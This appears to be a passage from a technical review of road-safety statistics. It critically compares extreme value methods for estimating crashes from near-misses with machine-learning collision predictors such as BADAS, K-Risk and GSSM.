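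Block maxima keeps one event per block, so it discards data when a block has several near-misses and includes an event that wasn't close when a block has none. Peaks over threshold avoids this, but its estimate depends on the threshold. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compares the two methods on PETs from 4,189 lane changes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses peaks over threshold because earlier research had found it more effective. *Learning from geometry-aware near-misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) uses block maxima to avoid choosing a threshold.

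### A worked example

Suppose a junction has 2,000 events a year with a TTC below a threshold *u* of 1.5 s, and the fitted scale *σ* is 0.3 s, so *u*/*σ* is 5. With a shape of 0, the probability of contact is e^(−5), or 1 in 148, which gives 13.5 crashes a year. With a shape of −0.1, the probability is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024, which gives about 2 crashes a year.

| Shape | Events a year with TTC under 0.5 s | Probability of contact per event | Crashes a year |
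|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 113 | 1 in 58 | 34.7 |
| 0 | 71 | 1 in 148 | 13.5 |
| −0.05 | 52 | 1 in 315 | 6.3 |
| −0.1 | 35 | 1 in 1,024 | 2.0 |
| −0.15 | 20 | 1 in 10,300 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a difference of only 0.2 in the shape parameter separates a junction with 13 crashes a year, which an engineer would rebuild, from one with none, which an engineer would ignore. A week of video would contain about 38 of the 2,000 events. Between one and two of them would have a TTC under 0.5 s if the shape were 0, and most likely none would if it were −0.2. Observing one such event in a week would hardly help an engineer tell which shape is correct.

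The standard error of the shape is about (1 + *ξ*)/√*n* for *n* events. If the true shape is −0.1, a week of video leaves a 95% range from about −0.4 to 0.2. With the scale held at 0.3 s, the predictions run from no crashes to more than 50 a year. A full year of video narrows the range to between 0.4 and 5 crashes a year. (In a real fit, a larger shape tends to come with a smaller scale, which narrows these ranges somewhat.) Two crashes recorded over the same year would by themselves put the long-run rate between 0.2 and 7 a year, so the near-misses would add surprisingly little.

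A stricter threshold makes the theory more accurate but leaves fewer events. To choose one, analysts plot the average amount by which events pass each possible threshold. Where the generalised Pareto distribution fits, the plot is a straight line and the estimated shape parameter stays steady as the threshold changes. Reading these plots takes some judgement, and Liu and colleagues used them to choose 1.1 s for one of their fits.

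Measurement errors also matter more than in a simple count. The roadside software tested in Kansas overestimated critical PETs by about 0.3 s. If a camera overestimated every TTC in the example by the same amount, then with a shape of 0 the predicted crashes would fall from 13.5 to 5.

### Predictions set against crash records

Researchers can check whether extrapolating from near-misses works by comparing the estimates with junctions' crash records, whereas checking a forecast of the thousand-year flood would mean waiting a thousand years.

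In *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* (2004), Songchitruksa and Tarko estimated the frequency of right-angle crashes at signalised junctions in Indiana from near-misses alone. They filmed each junction for eight hours, measured post-encroachment times (PETs) by hand, frame by frame, and fitted a version of block maxima that keeps up to three events per 15-minute block. They let the location parameter vary with the number of short PETs in each block and, at some sites, with traffic volume. They dropped four of the original 16 junctions because these had too few short PETs to fit the model reliably.

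These are their results for six of the remaining 12 junctions. The crash figures are daytime totals for four years, and the last column gives the standard error in brackets.

| Site | Recorded crashes | Predicted crashes | 95% interval | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87906 | 6 | 6.5 | 0 to 169 | −0.27 (0.09) |
| 87909 | 7 | 9.6 | 0 to 657 | −0.05 (0.12) |
| 97901 | 18 | 35.6 | 0 to 850 | 0.03 (0.11) |
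| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 | −0.11 (0.08) |
| 97905 | 7 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 | −0.45 (0.09) |
| 87907 | 3 | 0.0 | 0 to 0 | −0.83 (0.20) |

The recorded number of crashes fell within the model's 95% interval at nine of the 12 junctions, but an interval as wide as 0 to 850 crashes would contain almost any plausible number. A stricter test is whether the prediction itself is compatible with the recorded number, allowing for Poisson variation in the records. The predictions pass this test at five of the 12 junctions.

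At site 97905, the fitted model implied that the closest right-angle pass in four years would leave a gap of about 1.8 s, so it predicted no crashes of this kind, but seven had happened there. At site 97903, the model predicted too many crashes, probably because queues regularly backed up into the junction. Cars crawled past each other with short PETs but little danger, and the model extrapolated from these passes to 387 crashes.

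Songchitruksa and Tarko find the results promising because predicted and recorded crashes have a correlation of 0.93 when site 97903 is excluded. Excluding site 97901 too, which had by far the most crashes of the remaining 11, lowers the correlation to about 0.64. The typical error over the 11 sites was 6.0 crashes. Guessing the group's average of 4.6 for every junction would have given an error of 4.8, although calculating that average requires crash records, which the model doesn't need.

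Eight hours of observation was clearly too short. In a simulation, the team found that a few weeks would give intervals comparable to those from three years of crash counts. But they drew the simulated events from distributions fitted to the same data, so the simulation addresses random error but not the possibility that the tail has the wrong form.

Liu and colleagues recently ran a similar test using simulated traffic instead of video. They simulated the morning peak hour at five signalised junctions in Leeds, with a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. They ran each simulation five times, fitted a tail distribution to the TTCs from each run, and averaged the five predictions. At every junction, the average fell within the 95% interval around the number of police-recorded crashes, which ranged from 0.33 to 2.67 a year.

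Three years of records at a quiet junction give wide intervals, which may explain why this result looks much better than Indiana's. For a junction with one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. Predicting 1.2 crashes a year for all five junctions would also have fallen within every interval, with an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the model.

The predictions were also unstable. At one junction, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across five runs of the same simulated hour. At another, averaging the predictions from the five runs gave 1.79 crashes a year, while pooling their data before fitting gave 0.01. Pooling reduced the number of junctions within their intervals from five to three.

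The conversion to yearly crashes raises further doubts. It treats every hour of the year like the morning peak, which tends to overestimate crashes. The published formula also has no term for the number of conflicts in an hour, which tends to underestimate crashes when an hour has more than one conflict. Extending the tail to the point of contact should also predict every contact, including light bumps. The 100-Car study showed that the police never hear of most of those, so an accurate prediction should be well above the police count. Agreement with police records may therefore be partly coincidence.

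Still, extrapolating from simulated near-misses worked far better than counting simulated crashes. Scaled to a year, the simulated crash counts were zero at three junctions, 1,752 at the fourth and 47,304 at the fifth.

### Bayesian models and roadside objects

When each site has too few close events to determine the shape of its own distribution, one remedy is to combine data from several sites. A Bayesian hierarchical model gives each site its own parameters but assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution. Estimates for a site with few events are then close to the group's average, while estimates for a site with plenty of data depend mostly on that site's own events. Covariates, such as speed or lane width, let the parameters vary with conditions. *A novel approach for real time crash prediction at signalized intersections* (Zheng and Sayed, 2020) uses such a model to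 estimate risk separately for each cycle of a traffic signal.

Anis and colleagues extended the approach to roadside objects. Most extreme value models cover only encounters between vehicles, so they omit crashes into kerbs and barriers. Like Li, Anis and colleagues, they treated the road edge as another object a vehicle could hit, and looked three seconds ahead. They applied this to ten junctions on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami and the 18 one-way stretches between them. The trajectories came from Argoverse 2, a public dataset recorded by self-driving cars.

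The model has not yet been tested in the way the Indiana and Leeds models were. The team had yearly crash totals for the corridor but not the crashes' locations, so it checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to more severe near-misses. The team reported the result as an AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen severe event above a randomly chosen milder one. For encounters between vehicles, the AUC was 0.89 between junctions and 0.82 at junctions. For encounters with roadside objects, it was 0.79 between junctions and 0.75 at junctions.

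These figures are less impressive than they look because the model's inputs largely determine the severity it predicts. A near-miss counts as severe if its TTC is short, and dividing the distance between the vehicles by their relative speed, both of which are inputs, gives roughly the TTC. The AUC shows that the model can rank near-misses by how close they came to a crash, but not that its probabilities match how often crashes occur.

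The data would also make a crash forecast difficult. Argoverse 2 consists of 11-second scenes selected for their interesting interactions. Converting near-misses per scene into crashes per year requires knowing how much ordinary traffic the selection left out. All the roadside near-misses happened during turns, so the sample may contain few cases like a drowsy driver drifting off the road.

Pooling also left the shape parameter uncertain. For encounters between vehicles at junctions, the simpler model estimated it at −0.31, and the model with parameters varying by site estimated it at −0.68. These estimates put the end of the tail 3.3 and 1.5 scale units past the location parameter, respectively. The second model fitted the observed near-misses better, but that doesn't guarantee that it extrapolates better beyond them.

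### Adding a neural network and real crashes

In *NsBM-GAT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same distribution for a different task, warning a particular driver in the last few seconds before a crash. They used a drone to film 100 crashes on two busy expressway sections in Nanjing during the morning peak on sunny working days. They trained the model on the 70 crashes at a merging section and tested it on the 30 at a weaving section, where traffic streams cross. The aerial footage is valuable because it includes every vehicle around the ones that crashed.

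The margin is the distance between a vehicle and its neighbours. A graph attention network takes the speeds, positions and directions of a car and up to six surrounding vehicles. This neural network learns how much weight to give each neighbour and outputs the location, scale and shape parameters of an extreme value distribution for that moment. The team trained one network on the seconds before crashes and another on ordinary traffic. The system warns the driver when the two networks' distributions differ enough at distances up to the current one.

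The system was in a warning state for an average of 89% of the last second before the rear-end test crashes and 98% before the sideswipes. Without the neural network, the figure for rear-end crashes was 77%. The improvement is more convincing because the test crashes happened at a different site from the training data. On the training data, at one warning threshold, the system flagged 84 of 1,835 moments from ordinary traffic (4.6%), while the simpler version flagged 282. Almost every moment on a real road is safe, so a false-alarm rate near 4.6% would make nearly all warnings false.

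Chen and colleagues don't extrapolate a tail to contact or estimate a crash frequency. Their model learns from crashes directly, so its success doesn't support the idea that near-misses alone are enough. The theoretical case for the distribution is also weak here, because the theory concerns the largest of many readings, while the blocks last 0.2 s and can contain as few as two. The test result is evidence that the distribution may still be a useful output for a neural network.

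### Drivers who brake and drivers who don't

Every prediction of crash frequency above assumes that the same process produces near-misses and crashes, so that whatever makes a TTC of 0.5 s rarer than one of 1 s also makes contact rarer than 0.5 s. A similar assumption is plausible for tides, since the same wind and moon produce high water and very high water, but drivers respond to how close they are. An alert driver brakes harder as the gap shrinks, which makes extremely close events rare and can make the tail of the distribution end before contact. Crashes may instead come mostly from drivers who never braked.

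The 100-Car study suggests that this matters for rear-end events, since drivers reacted in every near-crash with a vehicle ahead but in only about a third of such crashes. It could also explain the predictions of zero crashes at Indiana junctions that had several, although having only eight hours of video is enough to explain some of those predictions.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Take the earlier 2,000 events with a shape of 0. Suppose that 1,900 involve prompt drivers, who let the margin shrink by an average of 0.3 s past the threshold, and 100 involve distracted drivers, who let it shrink by an average of 1 s:

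| Drivers | Events | Probability of contact | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1,900 | 0.7% | 13 |
| Distracted | 100 | 22% | 22 |

Distracted drivers account for 5% of the events but nearly two-thirds of the crashes. A hard-braking trigger seldom detects drivers who don't brake, so an analyst using near-misses from one would fit the tail of the distribution for prompt drivers and predict 13 crashes instead of 35. Roadside video would capture both groups, but distracted drivers would make up only about 2.5% of the events with a time to collision between 1 and 1.5 s. They become the majority only below about 0.2 s, where there are few events to fit.

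More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. Jonasson and Rootzén used these same statistics and found a mismatch between rear-end crashes and near-crashes, which is a reason to take the problem seriously. The problem is probably smaller where most drivers involved in crashes do react, or where a crash depends mainly on timing, as when two drivers enter a junction without seeing each other.

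Tarko (2018), in *Estimating the expected number of crashes with traffic conflicts*, starts from the driver's response instead of a general theorem about extremes. Tarko argues that when drivers are initially unaware of a hazard, their response delays follow a Lomax distribution. One simple model gives that result. Suppose each unaware driver has a constant chance of noticing the hazard in any tenth of a second. That driver's delay then follows an exponential distribution. If the chance varies between drivers according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, the delays of the whole group follow a Lomax distribution. The probability of a delay longer than *x* is

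*P*(delay > *x*) = (1 + *x*/*θ*)^(−*k*),

where *θ* sets the time scale and a smaller *k* means more very long delays. A crash happens when the delay uses up the whole margin.

The Lomax distribution is the generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape of 1/*k*, so it always leaves some probability of contact. In the worked example, with the scale at 0.3 s, a Lomax model cannot predict fewer than 13.5 crashes a year. This rules out implausible estimates of zero, and the long tail allows for a minority of very slow drivers. But the choice of distribution determines much of the estimate, and the analyst still has to estimate *k* from close events.

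The Indiana shape parameters were negative at 11 of the 12 junctions, several by far more than chance would explain, but a Lomax distribution cannot have a negative shape parameter. Possibly, many of those close passes involved drivers who had seen each other and judged the gap, and so were aware of the hazard throughout. An analyst using Tarko's method would have to remove such events first, but roadside video rarely shows what a driver had noticed.

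## Training a collision predictor on near-misses

An extreme value model estimates how many crashes a junction will have in a year, but a collision-warning system has to predict whether one car will crash in the next few seconds. Developers usually build such a system by training a model on recorded moments of driving, each labelled with what happened next. Too few of these moments lead to a crash to train the model well. Developers can instead give near-misses the same label as crashes, use near-misses only to rank moments by risk, or train on ordinary driving without labelling any events.

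### Near-misses labelled as collisions

The dashcam company Nexar gives collisions and near-collisions the same label. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 1,500 public videos of about 40 seconds each. The positives are 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions, and the negatives are 750 clips of normal driving.

The cameras recorded these videos after sensing hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of them by what had happened. Many of the normal clips presumably show drivers who braked hard without being in much danger. That makes them useful negatives, because a model can't score well just by detecting that the car is braking. But the dataset will lack clips of drivers who narrowly missed something and never reacted.

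Moura and colleagues kept only events in which the front of the camera car hit, or nearly hit, a car or truck. Ten annotators marked the time of each event and the alert time, which is the earliest moment an attentive driver could have seen it coming. The team used the median of the event times but the second-latest of the alert times, which gives shorter warnings. The alert time is on average 1.6 seconds before the event, and never more than 4.5 seconds.

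The accompanying challenge has 1,344 test clips of about ten seconds, half of them positive. The positive clips stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, so they don't show the outcome. The score is average precision, averaged over the three stopping times. Average precision combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of events that raise an alarm) over all alarm thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.5. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) compared the dataset with nine other public dashcam datasets and chose it because it was the only one designed for anticipating collisions and not just recognising them.

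In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained Nexar's own collision predictors. They started with V-JEPA2, a video model that Meta had trained to predict hidden parts of a video from the visible parts, and trained it further to output a collision probability from two seconds of dashcam footage. BADAS-Open, trained on the 1,500 public videos, had an average precision of 0.86 on Nexar's test set. BADAS-1.0, trained on 40,000 private videos, half of them collisions or near-misses, reached 0.91. An open-source forward-collision warning program scored 0.58, and two earlier academic models scored 0.48 and 0.53.

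Some of that gap comes from a difference in what the models are trained to predict. Older dashcam datasets count any accident in view, including ones that don't involve the camera car. In one of them, DAD, the team found that 150 of the 163 usable accidents involved only other vehicles. A model that learned from such data to react to a crash two lanes away would raise false alarms on Nexar's test.

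Average precision also depends heavily on the share of test clips that are positive. BADAS-1.0 scored 0.91 on Nexar's dataset and 0.95 on another, DoTA, but 327 of the 367 DoTA clips were positive, so random guessing would have scored 0.89 there. Its AUC on DoTA, which doesn't depend on that share, was only 0.72.

### More negatives, and what the scores measure

Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) describe the newest version, BADAS-2.0, in *Beyond the Beep*. They ran BADAS-1.0 on millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips it rated as risky to human annotators, who confirmed or rejected each one. The team also searched Nexar's archive for rare situations such as animals on the road, snow and fog.

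| Model | Labelled videos | Positives | Challenge score | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.925 | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 178,500 | 24,100 | 0.940 | 4.6% |
| BADAS-2.0-Flash (smaller) | 178,500 | 24,100 | 0.941 | 9.7% |

About 3% of the added videos were positives. The rest included clips that BADAS-1.0 had wrongly rated as dangerous and 34,900 hard-braking events that the team counted separately from near-collisions. The false-alarm rate fell by more than half, and the paper reports no loss of recall. The team also changed the model and its training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Still, the result suggests that a developer who already has 20,000 videos of crashes and near-misses may gain more from collecting harmless events that look dangerous than from more near-misses.

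The challenge score alone isn't enough to choose a model. The two versions in the last two rows rank clips equally well, but the smaller one raises about 65 false alarms on the 672 negative clips and the larger one about 31.

The 2025 paper defines the model's output as the probability that the camera car will be in a collision, but the training labels give it a different meaning. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability that a scene *x* leads to a crash, and *k*(*x*) the number of near-misses per crash in scenes like it. A model that learns from both as equal positives estimates something proportional to

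*c*(*x*) × (1 + *k*(*x*)).

As with pooled odds ratios, this does no harm if *k* is the same everywhere. If it varies, scenes that drivers usually escape from move up the model's ranking. An invented example:

| Scene | Crashes per 10,000 | Near-misses per 10,000 | Total positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in on a dry motorway | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Stopped car beyond a wet bend | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The wet bend is five times as likely as the cut-in to end in a crash, but the model would score the cut-in more than three times as high. The 100-Car data suggest that this could happen in practice, since the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with road surface, bends and traffic.

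Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. A driver in a near-miss had to brake or swerve at once, so a warning at that moment would hardly be a false alarm. The score makes sense as the chance that someone is about to need an emergency manoeuvre, but it is misleading when an insurer or fleet manager reads it as the chance of a crash.

The challenge counts collisions and near-collisions alike, so its results can't reveal this problem. A model that scored every near-collision above every collision could still get a perfect score. Reporting average precision separately for the two would be an easy improvement. The public dataset is more balanced than most, with roughly one near-miss per collision, compared with 11 in the 100-Car study.

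### Alerts that come too early

A model trained on these labels can also fail by warning too early. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to mark when they would have started to act in 726 collisions. The median was 1.70 seconds before impact, and only 5% of the marks came more than 3.47 seconds before. The team considers any earlier alert likely to be a response to normal variation in traffic. By that standard, BADAS-1.0 was often premature, since its average alert on Nexar's test came 3.9 seconds before the event. BADAS-Open averaged 4.9 seconds, and the two academic models averaged more than nine.

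The choice of label partly controls this. Developers have to decide how many seconds before an event count as positive, and the team tried three windows:

| Positive window | Precision | Recall | Average alert before event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.79 | 0.90 | 3.1 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.79 | 0.94 | 3.9 s |
| 2.0 s | 0.74 | 0.96 | 4.6 s |

Widening the window by one second moved the average alert forward by a second and a half and made more of the alarms false.

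Leads were much shorter on a newer benchmark of 888 clips of rarer situations. BADAS-1.0 averaged only 1.43 seconds on it, so most of the drop comes from the change of test, not the newer model. BADAS-2.0 caught 91.3% of events before they happened, with an average lead of 1.31 seconds. The smallest version in the family caught only 85.5%, but its average lead was longer, at 1.46 seconds, because it missed events that developed late and would have lowered the average. A longer average lead can therefore indicate a weaker model. Moura and colleagues put human reaction time at 0.7 seconds or more, so a lead of 1.31 seconds leaves a driver about 0.6 seconds to brake, enough to slow down by about 5 m/s. That would turn some crashes into near-misses and make others milder.

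Nexar's marketing is more optimistic. The company claims on its website to predict collisions 4.9 seconds before impact, which is the figure for BADAS-Open in the 2025 tests. Its researchers call leads of 3 to 5 seconds more realistic than those of the academic models, but they discount human alerts with leads longer than 3.47 seconds. Nexar (2026) announced that BADAS-2.0 was trained on two million real-world events, but according to the paper these are short clips cut from 178,500 videos, of which 24,100 show a collision or near-miss.

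The models also did worse on whatever the labels left out. BADAS-Open, which trained only on events with cars and trucks, had noticeably lower recall for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and much lower recall for animals. BADAS-2.0 trained on examples of all of these and improved, but it still predicted only 78.9% of animal events. The team points out that some animals enter the road too late for anyone to predict a collision.

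### Learning only which moment is riskier

A yes-or-no label either treats a driver five seconds from trouble the same as one half a second from it or relies on an arbitrary time window. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, avoid this by training a model on pairs of moments to learn only which is riskier. They argue that this is enough for a warning system, which needs to score dangerous moments above safe ones but doesn't need a probability.

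The model gives each moment a score *R*. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that moment *a* is riskier than moment *b*:

*P*(*a* riskier than *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))).

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct order. If *a* is riskier and scores 2 points more, the probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the probability is 12% and the penalty is 2.13. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, and an occasional wrong pair has only a limited effect.

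The pairs come from three sources. Within one crash or near-crash, a later moment counts as riskier than an earlier one. Across recordings, any moment from a crash or near-crash counts as riskier than any moment from a safe stretch of driving. The team also alters a recorded moment in a way that should make it riskier based on physics, for example by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed, and pairs the altered version with the original.

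These pairs determine the order of the scores but not their level, because adding 10 to every score would leave the differences unchanged. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore pull the scores around the moment of impact towards a fixed high value, and penalise earlier scores that exceed a slightly lower value.

Training the predictor takes very little data. The data were 180 crash and near-crash sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, which gave about 10,000 pairs for each training run. The model takes 13 numbers as input for each moment, such as speeds, vehicle sizes, direction and gap. It doesn't use video.

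The team compared the sources by the share of safe sequences that raised no false alarm, averaged over all alarm thresholds low enough to catch at least 90% of dangerous sequences. With 60% of the training events, pairs from within an event scored 0.91, pairs across recordings 0.90, and altered moments only 0.61. Physics alone evidently gives the right direction of each effect but not its size. Simulated driving alone scored about 0.20.

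No source pairs a crash with a near-miss. The moment of closest approach in a near-crash apparently gets the same high target as the moment of contact in a crash. The model can therefore learn how danger builds up, but its training doesn't show why some dangerous moments end in contact and others don't.

The rule that later moments are riskier can also be wrong in a near-miss. Suppose a driver 10 m behind a stopped car is traveling at 10 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s². The driver needs 6.25 m to stop, so braking will prevent a collision. Half a second later, the gap is 6 m, the speed is 6 m/s, and the deceleration required to avoid a collision has fallen from 5 m/s² to 3 m/s². The training pair still labels the later moment as riskier. The rule would be right in a crash where nobody braked, so it fits crashes better than the near-misses that supply most of the data.

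### Grades set by rules

The K-Risk dataset grades events by seriousness instead of pairing them. Huang, Li and colleagues describe it in *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026). They extracted 31,398 risky events from 20 public collections of vehicle trajectories from Europe, China and the United States. Each event lasts about five seconds and has a written description. The 1,036 most serious events form a separate near-collision subset.

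The team first scores every frame with a "driver risk field". This projects the car's path forward, spreads a band of risk around it, and adds up the risk wherever the band meets other road users, with higher weights for trucks, buses, pedestrians and cyclists. Only the top 10% of frames in each collection go forward. The next filter looks for hard braking, hard acceleration or an abrupt lane change that makes the situation measurably more dangerous. Rules then set the grade:

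| Grade | Any one of these is enough | Share of graded events |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Risk field in top 10%; braking or acceleration above 3 m/s²; time to collision (TTC) under 5 s | 76.8% |
| High | Risk field in top 1%; braking or acceleration above 5 m/s²; TTC under 3 s | 19.7% |
| Extreme | TTC under 2 s; projected paths overlap within 2 s | 3.5% |

For a sample of the extreme events, a language model receives the description and the warnings that the rules produced. It then explains the danger and recommends one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lane. The model does not grade the events. Experts reviewed its texts. The explanations may help train a system that has to describe hazards in words, but they are not independent evidence that an event was dangerous.

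A predictor trained on the grades will mostly learn to reproduce the grading rules. It could match the "extreme" label perfectly by calculating TTC and projecting two paths forward, without learning what leads to a crash. It would also repeat the rules' mistakes. A car closing on a queue at 2 m/s with a TTC of 1.9 s counts as extreme, although braking at about 0.5 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. Because the risk-field cut-offs are percentiles within each collection, the same scene could be graded high risk in a collection from a quiet motorway and moderate in one from a chaotic junction.

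A model could predict held-out grades almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting crashes, and this failure would be hard to detect using the dataset alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the low TTCs in K-Risk follow from how they selected events. The nearest thing to an outside check is a set of 262 extreme events, of which 14 (about 5%) ended in recorded collisions. There is no matching figure for the high and moderate grades, so it isn't known whether crashes become more common as the grade rises.

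The team used the 262 events to test a language model that chose an action in a simulator. The model crashed in 12 events on the first attempt, 7 on the second and 5 on the third. But it received feedback on its failures before retrying the same events, so the improvement is little evidence of how it would perform in new ones.

### Learning what normal spacing looks like

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) use no event labels in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. Their generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), also published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026), learns how much room road users normally leave each other in a given situation, then scores an encounter by how unusually small the gap is.

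The method rests on two assumptions. Collisions develop out of ordinary encounters, and in the same context a smaller gap always means more risk. It works like this:

1. Describe each moment by the gap *s* between two road users and a context *X*. The context includes their speeds, sizes and headings and the direction of the gap. It can also include weather, light, road surface and the last 2.5 seconds of movement.
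2. Train a neural network on ordinary driving to predict the distribution of gaps in each context. The network outputs the two parameters of a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve that allows only positive values. Training makes the observed gaps as probable as possible, with a penalty if a tiny change in context changes the distribution sharply.
3. For a new moment, calculate *q*, the share of gaps in that context that would be larger than the observed one.
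4. Find how many encounters *n* it would take for the observed gap to have an even chance of being the smallest. All *n* gaps are larger with probability *q*ⁿ, so *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *q*.
5. Take the base-10 logarithm of *n* as the score.

As an illustration, suppose that in some context the median gap is 20 m and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4:

| Gap | Share of normal gaps that are smaller | *n* | Score |
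|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 m | 4.2% | 16 | 1.2 |
| 7 m | 0.43% | 160 | 2.2 |
| 5 m | 0.03% | 2,600 | 3.4 |

In one analysis, Jiao and colleagues treated scores above 2.52 as dangerous, which corresponds to an *n* of about 331. In this example, a 5 m gap would count as dangerous but a 7 m gap would not. In a slow queue with a median gap of 6 m and the same spread, a 7 m gap would score below zero.

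The formula draws on extreme value theory, but *n* measures how unusual such a small gap is among normal gaps, not how often such encounters end in a crash. A score of 3 means that the gap would be the smallest of about 1,000 normal ones. The lognormal distribution assigns zero probability to a gap of exactly zero, so the measure can't be extended to contact as a fitted tail can.

### Tests on SHRP 2

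The team trained versions of GSSM on three sources: ordinary driving from SHRP 2, encounters at American junctions, and lane changes filmed by drones on German motorways. Each source supplied more than half a million samples. The version in the main test was trained only on the German lane changes, then tested on American crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2. This was a demanding test because the place, equipment and type of encounter all differed from those in the training data.

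The other measures in the test were four formulas that need no training. Two-dimensional TTC is familiar. Anticipated collision time divides the shortest distance between two road users by the rate at which it is shrinking. The emergency index measures how strong an evasive action would have to be, and time advantage is a predicted post-encroachment time. The false-alarm column below follows from the published precision:

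| Measure | Average precision | Precision at 90% recall | False alarms per 100 safe periods, at 90% recall | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.90 | 0.81 | 14 | 2.6 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.82 | 0.80 | 16 | 2.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.82 | 0.67 | 30 | 2.8 s |
| Time advantage | 0.70 | 0.64 | 35 | 1.7 s |
| Emergency index | 0.84 | 0.54 | 53 | 2.3 s |

(The median warning uses each measure's best overall threshold, not the one for 90% recall.) GSSM is the most accurate, and it transfers impressively well for a model of German lane changes. But its lead over anticipated collision time, a one-line formula, is small when the system has to catch 90% of events. A driver passes hundreds of vehicles on an ordinary trip, so a false alarm for one in seven of them would make a warning system unusable.

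The result depends on the type of event. For 1,787 rear-end events, a GSSM with weather and recent movement among its inputs had an average precision of 0.86, below the emergency index at 0.91 and both TTC-like measures at 0.87. At 90% recall, its precision was 0.93, higher than all of theirs. Its advantage was clearer for the 611 events with a vehicle in an adjacent lane. It had trouble with pedestrians, cyclists and animals, but there were only 31 of those events.

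Nearly all of this evidence concerns near-crashes. The test set has 2,481 near-crashes and 110 crashes, so a measure that missed every crash could still reach a recall of 96%. The version of SHRP 2 that the team used has 1,942 crashes, but the cars had only forward radar. The team left out events it couldn't reconstruct, events with something behind the car, and collisions with roadside objects such as kerbs.

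The final step of the selection favoured events that the measures could already detect. SHRP 2 doesn't record which nearby vehicle was dangerous, so the team used the measures to identify it. They kept an event only if enough measures showed risk rising for the same vehicle as the event developed. This removed almost half of the remaining events, including 172 of 282 crashes. The team used at least eight versions of GSSM alongside the four formulas in this step, which may have biased the choice of events towards GSSM. Every measure would probably be less accurate on the full set.

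### Unusual gaps and dangerous gaps

Li, Zhong and colleagues object that a harmless arrangement of vehicles can get a high score just because it is rare. Common hazards can also get low scores. If everyone on a commuter road follows half a second behind the car in front, the network learns that this gap is normal there.

Road surface is a good test of the objection. GSSM can account for a wet road only through the extra room drivers leave on it. If they leave too little, as the higher ratio of crashes to near-crashes on wet roads suggests, the model will treat a dangerous gap as normal. It learns how cautious drivers are, and their caution is a good guide to danger only where they judge danger well.

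More data doesn't necessarily help. Adding German lane changes to the SHRP 2 driving steadily improved detection of conflicts with merging vehicles and vehicles in adjacent lanes. When Jiao and colleagues added junction data, accuracy on crossing and turning events first rose and then fell. They suggest that the extra data shifted the network away from patterns it had already learned. A developer therefore has to choose the mix of ordinary driving carefully, and needs labelled crashes or near-crashes to check it.

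A physical measure of risk does not depend on what drivers normally do. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) defines risk as the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent a collision. This extends required deceleration to include swerving and needs no labels or training, but how dangerous a given value is still depends on the road's grip.

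### Ordered pairs against unlabelled driving

Li, Zhong and colleagues compared their model with GSSM and three of the formulas, first on the 100-Car data and then on SHRP 2 crashes, which it had not seen in training. The first two columns give the share of safe sequences without a false alarm, averaged over thresholds that catch at least 90% of dangerous sequences:

| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP 2 crashes | Precision at 90% recall, SHRP 2 | Mean warning, SHRP 2 |
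|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered pairs | 97% | 86% | 94% | 6.0 s |
| GSSM | 83% | 77% | 94% | 2.6 s |
| Emergency index | 84% | 45% | 70% | 2.1 s |
| Time advantage | 84% | 44% | 76% | 0.8 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80% | 52% | Not reached | 1.8 s |

The SHRP 2 columns are more useful because they cover real crashes and because the new model had trained on other 100-Car events. The new model raised fewer false alarms than GSSM on average, but the two were equally precise at 90% recall. Training on a few hundred labelled sequences therefore worked at least as well as training on hundreds of thousands of unlabelled moments.

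On the 100-Car data, a weighted combination of GSSM and the emergency index scored 96%, almost as high as the neural network. The combination has only six adjustable numbers, which the team fitted to the same ordered pairs. It may be the safer choice for a developer with few recorded crashes, since anyone can inspect the weights.

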